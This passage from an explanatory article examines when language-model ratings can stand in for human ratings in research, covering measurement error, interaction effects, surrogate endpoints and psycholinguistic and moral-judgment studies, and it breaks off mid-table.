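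The last row of the table shows the opposite case. This model's errors are pure noise with a standard deviation of 4, twice the spread of the human ratings within a condition. The variance of its ratings is 4.04 + 16 = 20.04, and the covariance with the human ratings is 4.04, so the correlation is

$$r=\frac{4.04}{\sqrt{4.04\times 20.04}}\approx 0.45$$

The noise has the same average in both conditions, so the raw effect is still 0.4 on average, although many researchers would reject such a model. The estimate is less precise, however. The variance within each condition is 20 instead of 4, so the experiment needs five times as many items. For an 80% chance of a significant result, it would take roughly 390 items per condition with human ratings and 1,960 with the model's.

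Pure noise is an idealization, though. On a scale from 1 to 7, a model can only err downward on an item that people rate 7 and upward on one that they rate 1, which tends to pull the conditions together. Yes-or-no labels have the same problem. If people label 60% of treated texts and 50% of control texts as sceptical, and a model mislabels a random 10% of the sceptical texts and 10% of the others, it will label 58% and 50% as sceptical. The effect shrinks by a fifth, from 10 percentage points to 8, even though the mistakes are random.

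### Rescaling and reduced spread

A model may use the rating scale differently from people. Suppose its ratings are an exact linear function of the human ones, *ŷ* = *a* + *by*, where *b* is positive. The correlation is then 1, as it is between Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures, but the treatment effect in the model's ratings is *b* times the human effect. If the model uses half the human range, *b* is 0.5, and a human effect of 0.4 points becomes 0.2 points.

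Rescaling of this kind can't reverse an effect or create one where people show none. It also leaves Cohen's *d* unchanged, because the standard deviation changes by the same factor as the effect. Comparing standardised effects therefore avoids the problem of rescaling, but *d* can be wrong even when the model gets the raw effect right. If the raw effect is 0.4 and the model's ratings vary too little, with a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 2, *d* rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Noise lowers *d* instead, from 0.2 to about 0.09 in the example with a correlation of 0.45.

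Both distortions appear in Brousse and Radpour (2026), *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*. They asked 108 people and the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B to read 60 sentences and rate the ability of the person described in each, from 1 to 5. Half the sentences contained *even*, which suggests that the feat is surprising, and half contained *only*. People's ratings averaged 2.07 for *even* and 4.31 for *only*, while Llama's averaged 1.41 and 5.00. The difference between the two words has the same direction for both, but their statistical analysis puts it at 3.58 points for Llama and 2.20 for people, which makes Llama's about 1.6 times as large.

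The model also gave every *only* sentence a 5, in all 20 repetitions and under all four layouts of the response scale. The standard deviation in that condition was zero, so a standardised effect based on it is undefined, and one based on the pooled standard deviation of both conditions would be inflated. In a test on some of the sentences, raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks among its possible answers, hardly changed this. When nearly all the probability is on one answer, repeated sampling keeps returning it.

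Models also differ in how much they compress ratings, which complicates comparisons between them. In *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026), which scores emotionality from 1 to 5, the average standard deviation within each sex in English was 0.195 for DeepSeek and 0.367 for HyperCLOVA X, so the same raw gap between women and men would give a *d* almost twice as large for DeepSeek. Compression can also lower *d* if it shrinks the gap between the groups more than the spread within them. The paper therefore also checks its ranking of models against raw differences and a pooled standard deviation.

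### Why interactions are more exposed

An interaction is the difference between two groups' treatment effects, so its bias is the difference between the errors in those effects. If both errors are the same, they cancel, and the interaction can be correct even though the main effect is wrong. The reverse is more worrying, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the main effect but add up in the interaction.

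The invented label from earlier raises liberals' ratings by 0.8 points and conservatives' by 0.2. With equal numbers of each, the average effect is 0.5 and the interaction is −0.6. If a model understates the effect on liberals by 0.3 points and overstates the effect on conservatives by 0.3, it gives an effect of 0.5 for both groups. Its average effect is then correct, but its interaction is zero.

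A framework by Petyr Perkowski, which Hullman and colleagues summarise, describes how this can happen with simulated participants. In the simpler version, each simulated person has a personal bias, and the prompt for each condition adds another. The personal biases cancel when the same simulated people appear in both conditions, so the average effect is right if the two prompts add equal biases. In the other version, the two kinds of bias multiply, as they would if a prompt distorted some people's answers more than others'. The average effect is then right if these distortions average out over the population, even if they are positive for conservatives and negative for liberals.

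Uneven use of the scale is a further threat. If a model rates all the items in the human order, it will usually get the direction of a simple comparison right. But an interaction compares the sizes of two differences, and the order of the items doesn't determine those. Suppose the model's average rating of each headline is the square of the human average, divided by 10:

| | No label | Label | Effect |
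|---|---|---|---|
| Implausible headlines, people | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Plausible headlines, people | 7.0 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Implausible headlines, model | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Plausible headlines, model | 4.9 | 5.6 | 0.7 |

The label changes people's judgments more when the headline is implausible, but changes the model's more when the headline is plausible. Spearman's correlation is still 1 because the four averages are in the same order for both, and Pearson's is above 0.99.

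Psychologists knew about this problem long before they used language models. Rohrer and Arslan explain in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* that some interactions appear or disappear depending on how a researcher scales the outcome, for example when the scale has a floor and a ceiling. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* discusses this problem for true-or-false judgments, which statistical models often place on an unbounded scale and then convert to a probability. On a logistic scale, a shift of 0.5 raises the probability of a "true" judgment from 50% to 62%, but from 95% to only 97%. Two statements can therefore show the same effect on the unbounded scale and very different effects in probability. Brousse and Radpour's model would be useless for finding an interaction among the *only* sentences, because a manipulation that made the people in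 them seem more able could not raise a rating of 5.

Interaction effects estimated from human data are also a less certain benchmark than average effects. With two groups of equal size, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of the average effect, because the interaction is the difference between two estimates, each based on half the data.

### Small errors everywhere are not enough

Ludwig and colleagues state the general requirement for replacing human measurements with a model's. Statisticians can define an average, a treatment effect or a regression coefficient through a moment condition, an equation in which some population average equals zero. Let θ be the quantity of interest and *g* the expression inside the average. For a mean rating, *g* is *y* − θ, and its average is zero exactly when θ is the mean. In simplified notation, model ratings can stand in for human ratings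 if

$$E[g(\hat{y},Z;\theta)]=E[g(y,Z;\theta)]\quad\text{for every value of }\theta$$

Replacing human ratings with the model's must leave unchanged every population average that the analysis relies on. A simple regression relies on the average of the residual, *y* − *b*₀ − *b*₁*Z*, and the average of that residual times *Z*. Using the model's ratings adds E[*e*] to the first and E[*Ze*] to the second, where *e* is the model's error relative to the human rating. Both additions are zero only if the average error is zero among treated items and among control items. A researcher interested only in the treatment effect, *b*₁, just needs the average error to be equal in both conditions, because an equal error changes only *b*₀.

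Ludwig and colleagues show that limiting a model's error on every item limits the distortion in an estimate, but that errors within the limit can still correlate with the variables under study and bias the result. In the running example, a model that is never off by more than 0.3 points could rate every treated item 0.3 too low and every control item 0.3 too high. The estimated effect would then be −0.2 instead of +0.4, even with a correlation of 0.99 between the model's ratings and the human ones. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that a model could safely replace the human measurement in every analysis a researcher might run only if it reproduced that measurement exactly for every text.

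Differential error can flip the sign of an effect only if it is larger than the human effect and in the opposite direction. An error of 0.6 points would have left the large contrast between *even* and *only* in place. But Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, point out that effects in the social sciences are generally small, so even a little measurement error can overturn a conclusion.

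Egami and colleagues simulated a typical analysis of labeled documents, in which a researcher regresses a yes-or-no label on characteristics of the documents. The automatic labels were correct for 90% of documents. Treating them as the true labels biased the coefficient by roughly 30%, according to Hullman and colleagues, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

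The intervals fail because they account for chance variation between samples but not for systematic error, which centers them on the wrong number. If the estimates are roughly normal, coverage of 40% corresponds to a bias of about 2.2 standard errors. Labeling four times as many documents would halve the standard error but leave the bias unchanged, so coverage would fall below 1%. Samples that large are easy to collect because model labels are cheap.

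### When a correlation is enough

If the same line relates human and model ratings in both conditions, apart from random noise, the correlation determines how many more items the experiment needs with model ratings. The number of items rises by a factor of 1/*r*², where *r* is the correlation within a condition. This factor is about 1.06 for a correlation of 0.97 and about 5 for one of 0.45. However, it is difficult to know that the line is the same in both conditions.

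Medical researchers face the same question with surrogate endpoints, outcomes that a trial can measure sooner or more cheaply than the one that matters. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) describes the example of hormone therapy after menopause. The therapy lowers cholesterol, and people with low cholesterol generally have less heart disease, but in a randomized trial the therapy increased cardiac events.

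The paper shows that even a perfect correlation within each arm of a trial doesn't guarantee the right sign for the effect. Suppose the human rating equals the model's rating for control items and 1.5 times the model's rating for treated items. If the model's average is 5 for control items and 4 for treated items, the human averages are 5 and 6. The model's ratings fall by one point, while the human ratings rise by one point. The conclusion would be safe if a given model rating implied the same human rating in both conditions, which statisticians call the Prentice criterion. It would also be safe if earlier studies allowed accurate predictions of how human ratings relate to the model's in each condition, which is rare in practice, according to the paper.

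Another approach compares whole trials rather than individual patients. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes an analysis of 12 breast cancer trials with 11,955 patients who received drugs before surgery. For patients whose tumors had disappeared by the time of surgery, the hazard of a later relapse or similar event was 0.44 times that of other patients. But a treatment's effect on tumor disappearance explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on these later events. Tumor disappearance lacked trial-level surrogacy, the property that effects on a substitute measure predict effects on the real outcome across many experiments.

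Two outcomes can be highly correlated because the same background factors influence both. A patient with milder disease tends to do well on both outcomes, whatever the treatment does. Similarly, people and a model both give an absurd headline a low rating, whatever a label does to either rating.

Some surrogates do pass the test. In eight trials of a different breast cancer treatment, survival without a relapse correlated at 0.90 with overall survival among patients, and treatment effects on the first explained 85% of the variation in effects on the second. But this relationship between effects can weaken over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, the corresponding figure for survival without progression was 98% across 10 early trials, but 46% in a later analysis of 22 trials. Buyse and colleagues attribute such declines partly to new treatments that patients can receive after the surrogate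 has been measured. Similarly, a model that has tracked the effects of one kind of manipulation may fail to track the effects of another.

Without human ratings, a researcher can learn little about the bias. Comparing the model with published norms usually reveals its errors only for unmanipulated items, which is half of what the formula for the bias requires, and leakage can make even those errors look smaller than they would be on new material. The researcher can also vary the model and the prompt. Ludwig and colleagues had five OpenAI models label financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news, using nine prompts for each model, and related the labels to stock returns. The size and direction of the estimated relationships depended on the combination of model and prompt. At least some of those estimates must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't identify which, and agreement could reflect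 an error that all the models share.

Checking the differential error directly requires human ratings from both conditions, and enough of those would make the model unnecessary. A high correlation reduces the number of human ratings the check needs. In the example with a correlation of 0.96, the model's errors have a standard deviation of only 0.5 within each condition, compared with 2 for the human ratings. About 190 items per condition, rated by both people and the model, would be enough to estimate the differential error to within 0.1 points with 95% confidence. Estimating the treatment effect to the same precision from human ratings alone would take about 3,070 items per condition. Correction methods use this smaller set of human ratings to estimate the model's bias, then subtract it from an effect based on many more model ratings.

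## Language research repeated with model ratings in place of human ratings

Some language researchers have tested whether published findings hold when a language model's ratings replace human ratings. In a substitution analysis, the researcher refits a published regression with the model's ratings and compares the coefficients with the originals. Psycholinguistics suits this test because its researchers often publish both their norms and the data from studies that use them.

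Studies can use ratings as the outcome of a regression, for example to find which kinds of words sound like their meaning. They can also use ratings as a predictor, for example of how quickly people understand a metaphor, in which case the outcome still comes from people. Most of these studies are observational, so their coefficients describe relationships between properties rather than treatment effects, but differential error distorts both in the same way.

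### GPT-4's ratings in published analyses

Trott (2024), in *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, presented substitution analysis as a new method and tried it on GPT-4. The study used six datasets of human ratings. Three concern words without context: the similarity of 999 word pairs, the similarity of 3,500 verb pairs, and the iconicity of 14,776 words, which is how much a word sounds like its meaning. The others concern words in context:

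- how related two uses of an ambiguous word are, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb" (672 pairs of sentences)
- how strongly a word in a sentence involves each of six senses and five parts of the body (112 words in four sentences each)
- nine properties, such as concreteness and arousal, of 379 ambiguous words with the meaning specified, as in "bow (ribbon)" and "bow (ship)"

GPT-4's ratings correlated with the human ratings on every property. Spearman's coefficient ranged from 0.39 for dominance, the sense of control a word conveys, to 0.86 for the similarity of word pairs.

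Trott then refitted three regressions. The first relates iconicity to eight predictors, including a word's frequency, its concreteness and the age at which people learn it. When GPT-4's ratings replaced the human ratings as the outcome, no coefficient changed sign, but those for word frequency, age of acquisition and sensory experience (how strongly a word evokes a sensation) changed significantly in size. The relationship with age of acquisition matters to theories of how children learn words because it suggests that iconic words are easier to learn.

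The regression for the relatedness of two uses of a word changed more. Its predictors include whether the uses share a sense, whether the word's meanings are related or only share a spelling, and the distance between the two uses in an older language model. Again, no coefficient changed sign, but four of the five changed significantly, and all four effects were smaller with GPT-4's ratings. The fifth, an interaction, did not change significantly, but this is only weak evidence that the effect is the same with GPT-4's ratings.

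In the third regression, the substituted ratings were a predictor. Trott used the ratings of senses and body parts to calculate a "sensorimotor distance" between two uses of a word, and used this distance to predict how related people thought the uses were. The distances based on GPT-4's ratings correlated at only 0.58 with those based on human ratings, but the regression explained 71.8% of the variance with GPT-4's distances and 71.9% with the human ones. The coefficient for GPT-4's distances was about a third smaller, at −2.36 compared with −3.42. The fit can be nearly equal despite this because the other predictors explain much of the variance. Part of the difference in coefficients may be due to scale, because a predictor that varies more gets a smaller coefficient for the same effect.

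To test whether two coefficients differ, Trott divides their difference by its standard error. For independent estimates the usual formula is

$$z=\frac{b_1-b_2}{\sqrt{SE_1^2+SE_2^2}}$$

The formula printed in the article has a minus sign under the square root instead of a plus, which seems to be a misprint and not a mistake in the calculations. For sensorimotor distance, the standard errors are 0.341 for GPT-4 and 0.483 for people, and adding their squares gives the *z* of −1.8 that Trott reports (*p* = 0.07). Subtracting them would give −3.1, which is clearly significant.

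A more serious problem is that the estimates aren't independent, because both regressions use the same items. Estimates from the same items usually err in the same direction, which makes their difference more precise than the formula assumes. If the two coefficients for sensorimotor distance correlated at 0.5, *z* would be about −2.5. Trott's test may therefore have missed some real differences. When the ratings are the outcome, a researcher can avoid the problem by regressing the model's errors on the same predictors, which estimates the biases directly.

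Trott also compared the correlations among the nine properties of ambiguous words, and here one did change sign. Arousal and valence correlate at 0.31 in the human ratings, so the more exciting words tend to be more pleasant, but they correlate at −0.16 in GPT-4's ratings. Yet GPT-4's ratings correlate with the human ratings at 0.66 for arousal and 0.76 for valence. Purely random errors would have weakened the correlation between the two properties to about 0.66 × 0.76 × 0.31, or 0.16, without reversing it, so GPT-4's errors must have been systematic. Another correlation, between a word's dominance and the size of the thing it refers to, rose from 0.09 in the human ratings to 0.38 in GPT-4's.

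Across all 36 pairs of properties, the correlations in the human ratings and those in the GPT-4 ratings correlated at 0.65, so GPT-4 partly reproduced the relationships among the properties. Trott concludes that researchers can substitute such ratings for human ones "without changing theoretical inferences". This holds for the regressions if the theory predicts only the sign of each coefficient, but not for a theory about how arousal relates to valence.

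### Where GPT-4's errors came from

Patterns in GPT-4's errors explain some of these changes. In the verb dataset, it rated antonyms as 2.53 points more similar than people did, on average. It also overrated the similarity of other complementary pairs, such as "win" and "defeat" or "multiply" and "divide". Opposites appear in much the same contexts, and earlier methods that infer meaning from context produced the same error. GPT-4's ratings still had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings across all 3,500 verb pairs, but a study comparing synonyms with antonyms would find too small a difference unless GPT-4 overrated the synonyms just as much.

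The errors in the relatedness ratings depended on whether two uses of a word shared a sense. GPT-4 overrated the relatedness of different senses, such as the cape in "red cape" and the one in "rocky cape". Trott fitted a regression that predicts the human rating from GPT-4's rating *G* and from *S*, which is 1 if the two uses share a sense and 0 if they don't:

$$\text{human rating}=-1.24+1.19\,G+3.48\,S-0.85\,GS$$

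When GPT-4 rates a pair 3, the expected human rating is 3.3 if the uses share a sense and 2.3 if they don't. At a GPT-4 rating of 2, the gap widens to 1.8 points. The expected human rating therefore differs between the two groups even when the model rating is the same, which violates the Prentice criterion from research on surrogate endpoints. This difference also explains why the effect of a shared sense shrank in the substitution analysis. Trott interprets it to mean that the boundaries between senses influence people's judgments more than the model's.

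Some patterns in the errors have less clear consequences. In the dataset of 999 word pairs, GPT-4's errors were larger for concrete words than for abstract ones, and larger for verbs than for adjectives. These comparisons used the absolute size of the error, so they don't show whether GPT-4 rated such pairs too high or too low.

### The human rule for generic sentences

People accept the generic sentence "Lions have manes" but reject "Lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes. In 2022, Ryu and colleagues explained such judgments with two other ratings. Prevalence is how likely people think it is that a member of the category has the feature, from 0 to 100. Cue validity is how likely something with the feature is to belong to the category, from −3 to 3: if a bird lays eggs, how likely is it to be a duck? For 64 sentences that attribute a feature to a category, they related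 acceptability *A*, also rated from −3 to 3, to prevalence *P* and cue validity *C*:

$$A=-1.81+0.04P+1.16C-0.01PC$$

The last term is an interaction that makes prevalence matter less when cue validity is high. With these rounded coefficients, raising prevalence from 20 to 80 adds 3 points to a sentence's acceptability when cue validity is −1, but only 1.2 points when it is 2. This is why people accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria" although few mosquitoes do.

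*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* reports the same analysis for twelve models, which answered the same three questions about the same sentences. Six were small open-weight models, four were larger models that answer directly, and two were reasoning models. The table shows a selection. The interaction is standardised, so the human and model figures are comparable. An asterisk marks *p* < 0.05.

| Rater | Correlation with human acceptability | Variance explained by prevalence and cue validity | Interaction |
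|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 55% | −0.17* |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.83 | 37% | −0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.82 | 24% | 0.04 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 18% | −0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 42% | −0.12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.68 | 10% | −0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.66 | 3% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.60 | 21% | −0.24* |

Across all twelve models, prevalence and cue validity explained between 3% and 42% of the variance in acceptability ratings. This share could differ from the share for human ratings even when a model's ratings correlated highly with people's. For Qwen2.5 72B, the correlation was 0.82, but the two factors explained less than half as much of the variance as they did for people. One reason is that human and model ratings can agree because of something other than prevalence and cue validity. For example, both people and models rate "Engineers are male" as less acceptable than those two factors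 predict.

In eight of the twelve models, the interaction went in the same direction as in the human data, but it was significant only in Qwen3 8B. Noise is a likely reason the other eleven showed no significant interaction, since each model gave one whole number per question, whereas the human ratings are averages over many people. When the human ratings of prevalence and cue validity replaced the models' own, the interaction went in the human direction in all twelve models but was significant in only two.

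Using more sentences also strengthened the results. The twelve models rated a second collection of 582 naturally occurring generic sentences, nine times as many as before, which should make the standard errors about a third as large. The interaction was significant in four models, and in seven when averages over each model's group replaced its own estimates of prevalence and cue validity. The paper therefore attributes the weak results on the original sentences to the small sample rather than to a different way of judging.

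This is good evidence that many models combine the two factors roughly as people do. It is weaker evidence that a study of these sentences would give the same result with human or model raters, because nobody has collected human acceptability ratings for the second collection. The interaction may also depend partly on the ceiling of the rating scale. In a regression that allows for this ceiling, the interaction in the models' own ratings was significant in one model instead of four. The human interaction also comes from an ordinary linear regression, so it could have the same weakness.

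The paper also tests whether a striking or dangerous feature makes a generic sentence more acceptable, as some psychologists have proposed for sentences such as "Mosquitoes carry malaria". All twelve models rated the features in such sentences as the most striking. But strikingness did little to help predict acceptability, and where it had a clear effect, it more often lowered acceptability than raised it. It isn't certain that people judge differently, because a 2026 experiment with human participants found that danger made generic sentences seem more justifiable only at intermediate levels of prevalence.

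Most models did rate a sentence as more acceptable when the feature was characteristic of the category and not merely common in it. The strongest predictor of acceptability was the model's own judgment of whether the sentence was factually accurate. People did not answer the same question about accuracy, so the study can't show whether they rely on accuracy as heavily.

### Model ratings as predictors of human behavior

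Some of the most favorable results come from research on metaphor. In *Can GPT replace human raters?*, Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 687 English and Italian metaphors from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. GPT-4o's familiarity ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.61 in English and 0.65 in Italian. They then used the models' ratings to predict how people had responded to some of the Italian metaphors in earlier experiments.

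In one of these experiments, participants decided as quickly as they could whether each of 64 metaphors made sense. They responded faster to more familiar metaphors, and GPT-4o's familiarity ratings predicted response times about as well as human ratings did. The coefficients were −0.038 with GPT-4o's ratings and −0.046 with human ratings. The *t* statistics, which unlike the coefficients don't depend on how widely each rater's scores are spread, were almost equal at −6.9 and −7.1. Akaike's information criterion, a measure of fit on which lower is better, was 1,331 with GPT-4o's ratings and 1,329 with human ratings. GPT-4o mini's ratings also predicted response times, with a somewhat worse value of 1,347, but GPT-3.5's did not.

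Another experiment measured the N400, a negative electrical response in the brain about 400 milliseconds after a word. It is typically weaker for familiar metaphors. Familiarity ratings from people and from all three models predicted this response over the center and back of the head. The coefficient was 0.95 for human ratings and 0.57 for GPT-4o's, with *t* statistics of 3.7 and 3.0. GPT-4o's ratings were still barely significant (*p* = 0.049) in a regression that controlled for other human ratings of the metaphors. In a separate N400 experiment, familiarity had no significant effect, whether people or models rated it.

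But the models' ratings did not reproduce the whole pattern. Human familiarity ratings also predicted the N400 at the front of the head, and the models' familiarity ratings didn't. Human ratings of imageability, which is how easily a metaphor calls up a mental picture, predicted the N400 in both areas, at least before the researchers added the other ratings to the analysis. No model's imageability ratings predicted it in either area. A researcher who used GPT-4o's ratings would have found the main familiarity effect but drawn different conclusions about where it occurs and whether imagery plays a part.

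A model's correlation with human norms was also a poor guide to how useful its ratings would be. GPT-3.5's familiarity ratings correlated at only 0.20 with human ratings across the Italian metaphors, yet they predicted the N400 about as well as GPT-4o's did. In the fuller regression, they fitted marginally better than human ratings. The collection method also mattered. GPT-4o mini's ratings predicted response times when the researchers used OpenAI's API, which let them make the output nearly deterministic and calculate weighted averages. Ratings from the same model on the ChatGPT website did not predict them and were less consistent between sessions.

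Results from a later metaphor study were more mixed. Pissani, Jobanputra and Demberg (2026), in *LLMs replicate metaphor norms based on word co-occurrence*, had eight open-weight models rate 300 two-word English metaphors, such as "early bird" and "sharp mind". The models' ratings correlated most strongly with human ratings on familiarity, at 0.58 to 0.77 for metaphors shown in a sentence. Correlations were lower for aptness, which is how well a metaphor captures its subject, at 0.24 to 0.46.

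Pissani and colleagues began with three relationships in the human norms. More familiar metaphors occur more often in a large collection of texts and are rated as more apt, and expressions rated as more metaphorical tend to be less concrete. Seven of the eight models reproduced the direction of all three relationships. DeepSeek-V3.2 did not reproduce the third, although the researchers write in their discussion that every model reproduced all three. The strength of the third correlation also varied widely. It was −0.40 in the human ratings, −0.13 in two models' ratings and −0.56 in another's.

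The models did worse at reproducing effects on comprehension. In an experiment with 24 of the metaphors, participants read sentences such as "John is an early bird so he can..." and chose the word that continued them. They were slower and less accurate when the wrong option, such as "fly", related to the literal meaning. With human ratings, more apt metaphors led to more accurate choices and faster responses when such an option was present, while more concrete metaphors led to slower responses. The effect of aptness on accuracy appeared with only one model's ratings, and its effect on speed appeared with three models' ratings.

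No model's ratings reproduced the effect of concreteness, and Qwen3 32B's ratings gave a clear effect in the opposite direction (−0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to −0.01, compared with 0.05 for human ratings). Qwen3 32B's concreteness ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.59 across all 300 metaphors, the second-highest correlation of the eight models, but at only 0.24 across these 24. A correlation from a large and varied set of items may therefore be a poor guide to the correlation in the smaller set an experimenter selects.

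Even the successful substitutions are weak evidence that model ratings can replace human ones. Only Apertus 70B reproduced the effect on accuracy, and its aptness ratings of these 24 metaphors were practically uncorrelated with people's (0.07). Three models reproduced the effect on speed, but none of their ratings correlated significantly with people's, and two of the models barely varied their ratings. With eight models and three effects to test, some of the matches could be due to chance.

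Model ratings of familiarity, the property on which models and people agree best, did little better at reproducing a human result for a different set of 24 metaphors, such as "The violent image rattled in her head". In the original study, participants chose the right interpretation more often when the metaphor was familiar. Pissani and colleagues repeated the analysis using six models whose familiarity ratings were consistent and correlated with people's. Only the ratings from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3-Next 80B showed a similar positive effect, and both intervals included zero. Llama 3.3 70B's ratings did not show this effect, although they had the highest correlation with human familiarity ratings, at 0.81. The correlation for Qwen3-Next was only 0.42.

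The two metaphor studies conflict less than they seem to. The effect of familiarity on response times in Mangiaterra and colleagues' data was strong enough to survive some error in the ratings. The human effects in Pissani and colleagues' experiments were much less certain. The interval for familiarity ran from 0.03 to 0.56, so modest errors in the ratings could easily make the effect disappear. Such failures reflect the small size of the experiments as much as the quality of the models. Pissani and colleagues recommend larger sets of items and advise caution with model ratings of aptness and concreteness.

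Hagihara and Miyazawa compared human ratings of 695 words that children learn early with ratings from four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on 21 properties. Rank correlations between human and model ratings were above 0.82 for some properties, including concreteness, and below 0.48 for others, including iconicity and arousal. Human and model ratings differed more for function words, such as prepositions, than for content words.

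They then correlated the ratings with the age at which children learn each word. Correlations based on model ratings differed from those based on human ratings by −0.27 to 0.28, depending on the model and property. That range is large for this kind of research, since a human correlation of −0.30 could become −0.57 or almost vanish. According to Asia Research News' *Does artificial intelligence understand word impressions like humans do?*, the models captured the general tendency for children to learn concrete words earlier, but some exaggerated the strength of such relationships. Random error in the ratings would have weakened these relationships instead.

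### Choosing sentences for an experiment

Psycholinguists also use ratings to select their materials. Before an experiment on reading times, for example, they ask people how plausible each sentence is, so that differences in plausibility don't distort the results. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2024), in *Large Language Models for Psycholinguistic Plausibility Pretesting*, tested whether models could provide these ratings instead. They used four sets of sentences with human ratings and collected 20 ratings of each sentence from each model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

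The best correlations between average model and human ratings ranged from 0.79 to 0.92. Ratings from two halves of each sentence's human raters correlated with each other at 0.87 to 0.94. GPT-4 was the strongest model overall, and its advantage was largest for unusual constructions such as "The park ranger documented which hunter the eagle had shot".

Amouyal and colleagues next checked whether model ratings would select the same sentences as human ratings. In two of the three datasets, they could keep most of the plausible sentences while letting in very few that people found implausible. In the third, they had to discard about half the plausible sentences to get a selection that was 80% to 90% correct. Finding reliably implausible sentences was easier than finding plausible ones.

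Many experiments need pairs of sentences that are equally plausible. For example, an experiment on whether similar nouns interfere with each other in memory might compare "The nurse fetched the patient" with "The nurse fetched the intern". If one sentence is less plausible, people may read it more slowly for that reason rather than because of memory. Researchers normally check that the two sentences are equally plausible with a *t* test on human ratings of each pair. The models' ratings varied much less than people's, so Amouyal and colleagues instead looked for a cutoff in the difference between the model's average ratings of the two sentences. They tried this on 40 pairs of plausible sentences.

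No cutoff worked well, and the share of the model's selections that agreed with the human test quickly fell to 40–45%. The model's ratings of individual sentences correlated with people's at 0.79, but the rating differences within pairs correlated at only 0.31. The model mostly captured which sentences were more plausible overall, and much of that cancels out in the difference between two sentences that share a subject and a verb.

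Noise in the human ratings can't explain the drop. Each sentence had 40 ratings, and the two halves of those ratings correlated at 0.91. Even if the human ratings of the two sentences in a pair correlated at 0.8, which would leave little real difference between them, a perfect model's predicted differences could correlate at nearly 0.9 with the human differences.

The abstract attributes this failure to GPT-4, but the test on pairs used GPT-3.5. With the same prompt, GPT-3.5 had a slightly higher correlation on those sentences than GPT-4 (0.79 compared with 0.76). Both models are now old, and newer ones may make finer distinctions. A researcher who needs matched pairs should still compare human and model differences within pairs, whichever model they use.

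Amouyal and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4 on three of their four datasets and tested it on the remaining one, holding out a different dataset each time. Its correlation with people improved slightly in one case and fell in the other three. For the sentences about hunters and eagles, it dropped from 0.92 to 0.62. Fine-tuning on human ratings of one kind of sentence may therefore not help a model judge another kind, which is a problem for psycholinguists, whose experiments often use unusual constructions.

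### Adding model ratings to human ratings

Trott recommends using models to supplement human raters, not to replace them. A researcher who would normally collect ten human ratings per word might need only five when combining them with a model's rating. Trott's full set of GPT-4 ratings cost about $320. At the US minimum wage, one human judgment per item would have cost roughly the same, even if no answers had to be discarded. GPT-4 saved money at those prices because each item needed ratings from several people but only one from GPT-4, and cheaper models save more.

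Combining human and model ratings reduces the model's systematic errors but doesn't remove them. If a researcher gives equal weight to the human average and GPT-4's rating, half of GPT-4's 2.53-point error on antonyms remains. Researchers need human ratings of a varied sample of items to discover such an error. Trott warns that without human ratings, datasets could drift toward the statistical biases of language models, and so could the theories built on those datasets.

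Mangiaterra and colleagues are more optimistic about replacing human raters of metaphors, especially with larger models. But they favor model ratings of familiarity and comprehensibility over ratings of imageability, and think people must remain the main subjects in studies of how metaphors are understood. The 2025 guide to collecting norms with language models likewise treats model ratings as an addition to human ratings.

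## Experiments that change the wording of the items

Most of the language studies compared people and models on a fixed set of words or sentences. Experimenters often change a text and measure the effect on its ratings, so a more direct test is to reword the items and check whether the model's ratings change as people's do. The clearest example concerns moral judgments.

In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 rate 464 short scenarios on a scale from very immoral to very moral. The scenarios came from five published papers and ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car. The model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with average human ratings.

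Dillion and colleagues called this result "just one anecdote" and suggested that moral judgments may be unusually easy to predict because they depend heavily on features that a model can easily detect in a text, such as an intentional act, some damage and a vulnerable victim. There were exceptions, such as coaches who rooted for the opposing team, whom people condemned but GPT-3.5 didn't. Dillion and colleagues expected models to supplement human participants, not fully replace them. Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) replied in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* that people are indispensable in various ways.

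### Thirty scenarios with a few words changed

A model that relies on such surface features should misjudge a scenario when a small change in wording alters what happened but keeps those features. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* by writing second versions of 30 of the scenarios, with nearly the same words but a different meaning. For instance, they changed "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" to end with "to shave him".

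The 374 participants each rated either the original or the reworded scenarios, from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B, and Centaur. Centaur is a version of Llama fine-tuned on about ten million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. Its developers claimed that it could "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language".

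The models received the same instructions as the participants, including a warning that some behaviors might seem bizarre and that this was not an error. Their prompt also contained example scenarios with ratings. The researchers repeated each query ten times and averaged the answers.

| Rater | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, reworded scenarios | Average change in rating |
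|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

The last column gives the average size of the change between the two versions of a scenario, whether the rating rose or fell. Some individual scenarios show how far people and GPT-4o mini diverged:

| Change in wording | People | GPT-4o mini |
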